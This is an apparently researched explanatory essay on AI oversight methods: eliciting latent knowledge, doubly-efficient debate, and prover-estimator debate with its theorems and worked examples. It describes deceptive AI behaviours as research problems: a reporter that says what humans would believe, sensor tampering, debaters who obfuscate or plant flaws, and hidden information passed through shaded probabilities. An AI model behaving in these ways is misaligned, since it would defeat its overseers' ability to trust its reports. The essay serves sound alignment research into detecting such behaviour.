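A reader of Christiano's translation post pointed out that a helper can also improve predictions without explaining anything. If the text is a list of fruit, the helper could give the person the answer, that the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", or a made-up story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Both lead to the right guess, so only the prior can reject them. Christiano had said in the post that the scheme depends on a correct prior over helpers, because otherwise the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model. He had no credible way to represent such a prior for complex programs, and described the scheme as a vague hope. He later thought this was slightly too pessimistic for translation, where a crude preference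 for helpers that mostly explain what terms mean might be enough.

### A model that predicts what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, return to the danger of plans that look good only on camera. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system chooses the actions whose forecast people would rate best. If those actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, the predictor must in some sense have worked this out, but the forecast video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases.

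The obvious approach is to add a second part, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will stay honest in harder cases. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A **direct translator** finds out what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
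- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

They differ only when something has happened that people can't detect, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake. Christiano has a similar worry that a model prompted for Klingon translations might give only what human researchers would conclude.

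Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then supply the correct labels. Suppose there are 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right, though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

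### Training that learns faster than science

AI assistants trained with debate or amplification could help people learn the physics they don't know, so that an operator could plan and label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they set aside all the other problems with these methods and assume that the assistants are as honest and helpful as their abilities and resources allow.

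The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors. The assistants add to human knowledge by something more like science, with hypotheses, experiments and explanations that people can follow. There is no reason to expect both processes to learn the same things with the same resources. Training a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The predictor may then use knowledge that the assistants can't explain with the resources available. A reporter that outputs what the best-informed humans would believe passes every test they can set, but it fails when the system exploits something beyond their understanding.

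This counterexample depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a method use only slightly more computation than training a similar system without safeguards. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) points out that this is the report's only objection to debate and amplification, and that competition hardly seems to matter to someone guarding a diamond. That is a fair criticism of the example. With enough computation, the assistants might catch up with the predictor, and the counterexample gives no reason to think their answers would be wrong. But the requirement makes sense for AI development in general, because Christiano and colleagues worry that someone will deploy the system that takes less computation if it works well.

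Imitative generalisation seems to avoid the efficiency problem. It searches directly for the best way to extend a person's picture of the world, so it might find what gradient descent finds. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The picture that predicts best may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". It might describe only atoms, or use concepts that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. A person could use it to forecast the video and still not know whether the diamond was safe.

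The authors don't regard this as hopeless. They compare it to a situation in which aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the code. Working out the underlying rules alone might take tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the simulation run might soon see which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. The authors wanted to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence but could not.

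### Penalties for dishonest reporters

If better data can't separate the two reporters, training could penalise some feature of the human simulator's calculations. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and find a counterexample to each.

A complexity penalty should favour the direct translator, which only has to locate a few concepts, over the human simulator, which contains a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, so translation can become the more complex task as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours.

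A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the direct translator may be able to look up the answer, while the human simulator has to reason it out again. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed in training takes too little computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether some set of training questions would require enough.

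Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out that the diamond is gone before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter can then finish sooner than an honest one by stopping as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

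Another suggestion is to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. A reporter that described tampering only when people could have noticed it themselves would look suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that also works out which answers will look consistent.

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center hoped for significant progress within a year. The organisation later awarded prizes for new proposals, one of which was to penalise reporters during training if they were easy to adapt to different predictors. A human simulator should be easy to adapt because it needs only the predicted video, whereas a direct translator is tied to one predictor. The organisation's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of an obfuscated human simulator that works only with the predictor it was trained on. Adapting it to another predictor is as hard as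 training a new simulator from scratch. Because it is hard to adapt and still simpler than a direct translator, the penalty doesn't remove it.

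## First revision: doubly-efficient debate, with the whole argument written out

In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater relies on steps that nobody has written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevented this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which the first debater writes out the whole argument before the second replies. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both need only modest resources. The dishonest debater should lose even with unlimited computation.

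An example used for doubly-efficient debate is a language model that drafts laws and contracts. Any passage can matter, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so an expert would have to read the whole draft to produce one training label. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise it. With doubly-efficient debate, a person should need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the document is.

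### Human judgement as a black box

The 2018 theorem treated the judge as an algorithm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. It stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results. The debaters argue about the result of a computation, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some instructions require a query to the oracle, for instance to decide whether a clause is clear.

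A debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, while the judge consults it by asking an actual person. Only the judge's questions count as human effort, so the debaters can make millions of predictions without adding to it. They can also lie about what they predict. After training, the two models still debate each answer, but no person judges. Users trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

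Many well-known ways of checking an untrusted machine don't work when a black box is involved. A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen and colleagues quote AISI's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

Shamir's theorem about a single prover fails this test. His proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker catches a lying prover by evaluating the resulting formula at random numbers, such as x = 7. This doesn't work when x stands for a human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is clear, because a person can't say what would follow if the clause's clarity were 7.

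Other famous theorems use the same trick and fail for the same reason. In each case, provers who compete can replace the ones that no longer work:

| Class of problems | Enough without a black box | Enough with a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other | Two competing debaters with cross-examination |
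| RE: a program can confirm every "yes", given unlimited time | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point to places in a record of unlimited size |

The last row is only of theoretical interest, because no real model has unlimited memory. The requirement to relativise is only a rule of thumb, because some computations don't need a second debater even with a black box. Chen and colleagues prove that one prover is enough when the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. If the prover has limited computation, the checker needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making tasks robust in this way by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. If the black box has a simple algebraic form, which they suggest for databases, a single query is enough.

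### One disputed step

In the simplest version, every question to the oracle has a fixed answer. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes", and Bob disputes it:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on. If the step calls for human judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

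If the true answer is "yes", Alice can write out the real computation, and no objection will succeed. If it is "no", any record that ends in "yes" must contain an error, so Bob runs the computation himself and names the first step where her record differs from his. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem without a debate. The judge needs at most one human answer, however large T is.

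Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write out every step of her argument. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in a given interval, she has to write out calculations that rule out every candidate in it. There are about 10³⁰⁸ numbers up to the square root, so she can't do this for all the intervals. If she just states the claim, Bob can point to it as a step that doesn't follow.

The counterexample that uses a tree of logical claims with one false leaf fails too. In an ordinary debate, Alice only had to split claims 20 times, but now she has to write out all 1,048,576 leaves. A person must be able to judge each leaf, so Bob can predict the right answer to each. Checking them all takes him about as much work as writing them took her.

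Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination that resembles the halving procedure for counting primes. Alice describes the computer's memory halfway through the computation, and Bob picks the half that contains the error, which he can find by running the computation from any state she describes. If the memory has size S, the judge has to read roughly log T descriptions of that size, so this version suits computations that need little memory.

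### When people give different answers

Human answers are rarely fixed. If 100 people read the same study, 75 might say it has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer "yes" with some probability, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The computation's result is then random too. Alice claims it ends in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and Bob has to show that it does so less than a third of the time.

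At each step, Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes". The debaters then draw a random number together to decide which result to use. A fresh copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. If the copies supply 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24 and the draw is 0.24. If Alice stated a probability of 75%, any draw up to 0.75 means "yes", so the result of this step is "yes". The draw is random as long as at least one copy chooses its number at random.

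This also deals with the rigging problem from the 2018 paper, in which Alice chose the chance events and steered a simulated epidemic toward a very improbable outcome. She no longer controls those events, and the protocol doesn't have to set all the random numbers in advance.

Bob can stop the debate at any step by claiming that Alice misstated the probability. In the review of caffeine research, for example, Alice might exclude a study and say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, that one question goes to many human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

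"Close enough" leaves Alice some room to cheat, because she can shade every probability by slightly less than the judge will notice. Over a long computation, these small errors could change the result. The theorem therefore applies only to computations that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small errors can spread. If O and O′ are two oracles, and M is the computation, the condition for a number K is

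|P(M says "yes" with O) − P(M says "yes" with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

The inequality has to hold for every input and every other oracle O′.

Suppose a computation uses 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question, and each person's probability of answering "yes" is off by 0.1 percentage points. The average share of "yes" answers moves by at most 0.1 points. But if the computation checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a single changed answer reverses the result. If each person had been certain to give a particular answer and now has a 0.1% chance of giving the other, the result is right only about 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless when human answers are uncertain.

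The protocol very probably catches any stated probability that is off by 1/(150K) or more. Smaller errors can together shift the final probability by at most K times that amount, or 1/150. The table gives the costs up to constant factors, where l is the length of a question to the oracle:

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, memory of size S, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
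| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| Varying answers, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

With varying answers, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises this to about 98%. Every computation satisfies the condition for some K roughly as large as T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a million steps, K must be well below 1,000.

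A constant number can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. A tighter proof would presumably need fewer, but the judge would still have to measure a share to within 1/600, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers with ordinary sampling. The theorem shows how human effort grows with the length of the task, but it doesn't give a practical way to run a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved it in the proof-checking language Lean, with different constants, mainly to learn the language.

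The tolerance also lets a debater pass on information unrelated to the verdict. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. She shades each probability slightly up or down depending on that hidden claim. If K is 1 and she shades by less than 1/2,400, her chance of winning barely changes. The information she passes on grows with the number of steps and the square of the shading, so with shading this small she needs millions of steps.

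Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last N steps. With N = 100, this catches consistent shading ten times smaller than a one-step check could, but the judge has to gather human answers for all 100 steps.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2023 theorems count human answers, whereas *Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits the judge must read. That number grows only logarithmically for everything efficient debate can decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that efficient debate can decide any question a judge can settle by reading so few bits. The questions it can decide are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the question's length.

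The judge can't do much better than this. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places the judge could look across all possible runs. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, k must be at least 20. Choosing places at random would save at most about three bits.

Raising this minimum even slightly would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If someone proved that a problem in P needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, where n is the question's length, then any logic circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates. The best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

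These results assume all-powerful debaters and don't account for the length of the transcript, so they offer no protection against obfuscated arguments. Even if the judge needs only 20 bits, Bob still has to know which step to point to. The bits are also not human judgements. The paper leaves open how the count would change if the judge had to consult people about their values, or if the judge were a language model whose decision rule the debaters couldn't inspect.

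### Every line justified in advance

Doubly-efficient debate keeps the judge's work small by giving the debaters much more to do. In the code review from the prover-estimator paper, Bob attacked one function and Alice defended only that function. Under the 2023 protocol, Alice has to justify every line of the change before Bob says anything, including every library call and version number the justification depends on. If the change has 10,000 lines and each needs 200 steps that a programmer could check, Alice writes two million steps, Bob works through all of them, and the judge looks at one.

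Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key limitation that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge correct, given enough time. Alice may also propose a solution, such as a plan for answering the question about caffeine, but she must then write out the argument that the plan works. The work required stays essentially the same.

The protocol thus covers the same kind of problem as the MA limit that Barnes and Christiano reached in 2020, with human judgement added as an oracle. It doesn't let debate settle questions beyond that limit, but it reduces human effort because nobody has to read the whole argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, likewise describe it as working for debaters with limited computation but solving a narrower class of problems.

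The theorems also assume that both models can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. If Bob mispredicts what people will say, he may object to a correct step and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate the models. They also ask whether debate could cope with a judge who is wrong on a limited set of questions, the problem Irving took up in his 2025 post on systematic human errors.

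### Short for the model, long for a person

One objection is that some of a model's reasoning can't be broken into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers the strongest form of this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so if the thesis is right, the version of the reasoning that people can judge is at most polynomially longer than the model's own.

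But a polynomial factor can be enormous, since squaring a million steps gives a trillion. The essay's example is a model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. The model applies the rule in a moment, but a justification that people could check might be about as long as the training dataset. A guarantee that the honest debater needs time close to T is useless if T is that large.

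The obvious remedy, which Barnes and Christiano had hoped for, is for Alice to write out only the short version of her argument and expand the step that Bob disputes. To study this, the essay adds a second oracle to represent the models' knowledge. It can answer every question that people can answer and some that they can't, and it can also reply "I don't know". Each of its answers has a longer justification that relies on simpler questions, whose answers can have justifications of their own, and so on down to questions that people can judge.

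If an argument has ten levels and each justification takes 100 steps, a debate that expands one step per level needs about 1,000 steps in total. The fully written argument would have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, steps.

However, this brings obfuscated arguments back. In the fully written version, people could judge every step, so Bob could always work out the right answer. Now Alice can build her argument from questions the models would honestly answer with "I don't know", and give a definite answer to each. For RSA-2048, she answers "no factor" for each of the million intervals. Bob knows she is guessing, but he would have to check every interval to be sure of exposing her, so the debate no longer saves work.

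## Second revision: prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice again expands only one point of her argument at a time, but Bob now estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to say where she went wrong. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show which probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in it in July 2026.

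This is an easier job for Bob, as an example from code review illustrates. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to name a bug, but here he can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work. An honest Alice can overcome his doubts by supplying enough tests to show that the code very likely works, even if no single test is conclusive.

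### One round

Suppose the question is whether most of twelve studies show that a drug works. Alice answers yes, and Bob gives an opening probability that the answer is yes. A round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims. Here there are twelve, each saying that a particular study is sound and supports the drug. Both debaters know the rule for combining the answers, which in this case is a majority vote.
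3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers. This also fixes his probability for each sub-claim.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule to it. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

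In the last round, a human judge decides whether the current claim is true, so there is no draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies any evidence the judge needs, such as a passage from the study. As in cross-examination, this stops Alice from adapting her evidence to the point in dispute.

Bob gives probabilities to whole combinations of answers because sub-claims can depend on each other. He can therefore avoid treating a million answers about the factors of RSA-2048 as independent by giving probability only to combinations in which at least one interval contains a factor.

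The judge's final decision was a check on Alice in earlier protocols, but it is now a check on Bob, who could otherwise invent his probabilities. However, Bob can no longer present counterarguments. If he knows that the production system runs a different version of a library, he can only lower a probability, and a dishonest Alice will steer the debate to a different claim. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes the question of how to bring back counterarguments without also bringing back obfuscation.

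### Why the rewards grow

The rounds count down from d, the number of times Alice splits a claim, to 0. Her reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (outcome − p)

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim. The outcome is 1 if the draw or the judge supports the claim and 0 if not. The number a is 1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

Before the first round, the protocol also draws a "yes" or "no" using Bob's opening probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob's total is always the negative of hers.

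Alice's argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims can reverse its conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose eight of the twelve studies support the drug. Bob can remove the majority by supposing that two of the eight don't. If he picks the two at random, his probability for each of the eight is 25 percentage points too low, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4 for this claim.

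Now suppose that a claim is true and Alice can defend it with an argument that has two levels of splitting, each with ρ = 4. Bob lies and gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, an error of 80 points. Alice says that his probability is too low. If he then gives honest probabilities for the sub-claims, the draw contradicts him and she collects her reward. He can stay consistent by lying about the sub-claims too, and because ρ is 4, errors of 20 points on each are enough. Alice picks the sub-claim where his error is largest. One level further down, he needs errors of only 5 points.

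| Where Bob stops lying | His remaining error | Multiplier | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Round 0, where the judge decides | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The multiplier grows fourfold each time the error shrinks fourfold, so Bob loses 0.05 wherever he stops. His lie also reduced Alice's opening reward, but that gained him only 0.8/64, or 0.0125. If the multiplier had stayed at 1/16 throughout, he could have kept lying until the judge caught him, lost about 0.003, and made a net gain.

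### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose one to dispute, so he would lose three times out of four.

Bob now says that exactly one of the four sub-claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 3/4 chance of being true. The combination the protocol draws always contains one false sub-claim. This agrees with Bob's earlier statement that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

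She then picks a sub-claim at random for the judge to decide and bets that Bob has underrated it. Three times in four the sub-claim is true, and she gains 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Once in four it is false, and she loses 3/4. Her expected gain is

3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0

Betting that Bob has overrated the sub-claim also gains her nothing on average, because she wins 3/4 one time in four and loses 1/4 three times in four. She also did not earn the opening reward by lying. If ρ is 4 and there is one level of splitting, she could have earned 1/16 from the same Bob by admitting that the claim was false.

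Another level of obfuscation doesn't help her. Suppose she splits each of the four sub-claims into four, so that one of the sixteen is false. Bob gives each a 15/16 chance of being true. If she bets that a random one is underrated, she gains 1/16 with probability 15/16 and loses 15/16 with probability 1/16, so her expected gain is again zero.

### What an honest and a dishonest Alice can earn

The main theorem has two halves:

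- **Completeness:** an honest Alice can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computation he has.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to her accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. Her accuracy is the share of questions she answers correctly.

The completeness guarantee requires Alice to have a ρ-stable argument for the right answer and to know the right answer to every sub-claim that could come up. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of all questions.

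The soundness half requires neither. Alice may use an unstable argument full of questions that nobody can answer, and Bob can still keep her reward low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose.

If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, an honest Alice earns 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. An Alice who is right 60% of the time earns at most 60% of that, plus η, so she can earn much more only by becoming more accurate.

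A second theorem extends this to training. If training reaches an approximate equilibrium, Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where the developers choose ε. This requires that stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that training bring each player's average reward to within the same amount of the best that player could get. With ε = 1%, Alice is right on more than 95% of questions, but in the five-level example stability and her knowledge can each fail on only about one question in 410,000.

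Developers could use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked. If the average is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) and Bob is replying as well as he can, Alice must be answering almost everything correctly. If she can't find stable arguments that she understands, her reward falls below a known threshold.

In prover-estimator debate, the gap between honest and dishonest rewards is roughly 1/ρ^d, which is small but much larger than in ordinary recursive debate. Suppose Alice splits every claim into twelve, over five levels, and only one of the 248,832 claims at the bottom is false. In ordinary recursive debate, if Bob picks a branch at random at each level, he reaches the false claim once in 248,832 debates on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that training with prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates, or about 1,000 here, to get a useful signal.

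### Why Bob's numbers only have to convince Alice

Bob often can't work out which sub-claims are true, so the soundness proof requires only that Alice can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth.

The precise condition compares two lists of answers to the sub-claims: the true answers, and answers drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities. A test is any small computation that takes the question, Bob's probabilities and one of the lists, may call Alice, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are good enough if no test's average output over many questions differs by δ or more between the two lists.

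The proof shows that such probabilities exist by correcting a bad Bob until he becomes a good one:

1. Fix Alice's strategy, and start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely.
2. Look for a test that can tell his draws from the true answers.
3. Adjust his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, and make sure they still add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

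Suppose Alice is usually right when she picks the third sub-claim and says that Bob has overrated it. A test can detect this pattern by calling Alice and checking what she picks. The correction lowers Bob's probability for the third sub-claim in those cases.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, which reduces a series of errors by taking small steps, even when an opponent chooses each error after seeing the previous step. A standard result limits the number of corrections to roughly 2^q/δ². Bob's finished strategy replays the list of corrections on each new question, which requires many calls to Alice but not the true answers used to produce the list.

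Alice can gain almost nothing against these probabilities. Her reward in a round depends only on her choices, Bob's probabilities and the answers drawn, so it is itself a test, and replacing the drawn answers with the true ones would change her average reward by less than δ. With the true answers, her reward depends on whether she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error on the sub-claim she had just picked. Predicting that is also a test, so it earns her less than δ on average, and her total average is less than 2δ per round.

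The opening reward works the same way. Bob's opening probability is indistinguishable from the true answer, so Alice's answer matches a draw from it about as often as it matches the truth, which is how her accuracy enters the theorem. Bob can reduce the leftover error η by making more corrections.

The proof works only if Alice's strategy is fixed before Bob's. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower gives the best reply to it. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her. They also suggest reading Bob's probabilities from the model, either by sampling several answers or by using the probability it assigns to the word "true".

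### Bob has to know what Alice knows

Gurkenglas, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with four sub-claims, Alice could deliberately make the third one false. Bob can't tell them apart, so he gives each a 3/4 chance of being true. Alice then says he has overrated the third, and gains 3/4 when the judge finds it false. Planting a mistake and pointing it out would therefore earn her twelve times the 1/16 she would get by answering honestly.

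Irving replied that the protocol is meant for debaters with similar knowledge and computing power. In the theorem, Bob can call the same functions as Alice, so he can find out what she would pick and lower his probability for it. In practice, the debaters would be the same model or similar ones, and Bob could see Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from. Irving thought she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from Bob under those conditions. Irving acknowledged that the paper had failed to spell this out, because he and his colleagues had taken it for granted for years.

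The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, or a very different one. Irving says the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" invariant. Two copies of one model may not be enough if Alice can keep private notes. For example, she could multiply two large primes and build a sub-claim around the product without telling Bob the primes. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues don't need this condition.

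### A strategy that nobody can write down

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. Each correction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their procedure "cannot be run". Researchers at UK AISI, writing about the first version of the protocol, thought that exponential time was probably unavoidable. They asked for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a faster procedure would work.

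Developers would therefore have to hope that ordinary training finds a good Bob. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that the mere existence of a small strategy is too weak a guarantee to matter in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with the protocol, but Bob's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate. They blamed a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn through gradient-based training, and thought their small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They did not consider the result a refutation of the theory.

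The strategy is also small only by the standards of complexity theory. The proof describes it as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, some of which call Alice. For questions of length n, its size is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob handles each of the 2^q combinations of answers to the q sub-claims separately. The number of corrections grows with 2^q, each correction involves all 2^q combinations, and writing out the full set of probabilities adds another factor of 2^q. With four sub-claims, 2^(3q) is 4,096. With twelve, it is about 69 billion, and with 99, about 10⁸⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, so in their analysis this factor doesn't grow with the length of the question.

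The bound on Bob's circuit also grows because the error η has to be much smaller than the honest reward. The second theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1). For q = 12 sub-claims, d = 5 levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, the factors 2^(3q) and 1/η² multiply to about 10²², while the whole tree has only 248,832 claims at the bottom. Each additional level widens the gap, because it multiplies the tree by 12 and the bound by at least ρ² = 16. If the guarantee required a Bob of this size, writing out the whole argument and using doubly-efficient debate would take far less compute.

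The formula is only an upper limit, though, and a trained model may need much less. A model that understands clinical trials can give sensible probabilities for twelve studies without considering all 4,096 combinations. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether some of the factors can be removed, and also asks whether a protocol could work without giving Bob more computation than Alice. Until someone answers these questions, the theorem is evidence that obfuscation has no fundamental advantage over estimation, but weaker evidence that any particular Bob can keep up with Alice.

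The results also hold only on average over the questions used in training. A test that exposes Bob's mistakes on one rare question barely changes the average, so the procedure can leave those mistakes uncorrected. On such a question, a dishonest Alice might win every time. The theorem also does not cover users who later ask different kinds of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the payoffs push the debaters towards correct answers, but the judge cannot always tell who is right.

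When Alice can't produce a good enough argument for any answer to a question, the theorem doesn't constrain what she answers, though developers can tell from her low reward that something is wrong. UK AISI suggests trying to prove a weaker property, that Alice gives her honest best guess. One possible definition is that no small circuit that can call Alice does much better than chance at telling her correct answers from her incorrect ones.

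### Sampling instead of estimating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months after their correction, Li and colleagues, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, published a protocol with a guarantee for every individual question. The protocol works for the same stable arguments, and Bob's strategy is explicit.

In the new protocol, Alice must commit to an answer for every sub-claim. Suppose she says that eight of the twelve studies support the drug and concludes that most do. If that conclusion is false, at most six support it, so at least two of those eight answers are wrong. Bob picks one of the eight at random and has at least a 25% chance of hitting a false answer, even if he has no opinion about any of the studies.

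If Alice says that seven studies support the drug, a single wrong answer would reverse the conclusion, and Bob may have only a one-in-seven chance of picking it. He can object that the argument is too sensitive, and if the developers have set the limit at ρ = 4, Alice loses immediately.

For other ways of combining answers, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice is lying and the sum is at most ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim she has answered falsely.

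The debate continues on the sub-claim he picks, and after d levels a person judges the remaining sub-claim. The debate catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d, while an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument always wins. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024, and about 4,700 independent debates catch it with 99% probability.

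Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. The protocol also doesn't rely on Bob knowing what Alice knows. Alice gains nothing from knowing where she planted a flaw, because Bob's random choice determines where the debate goes.

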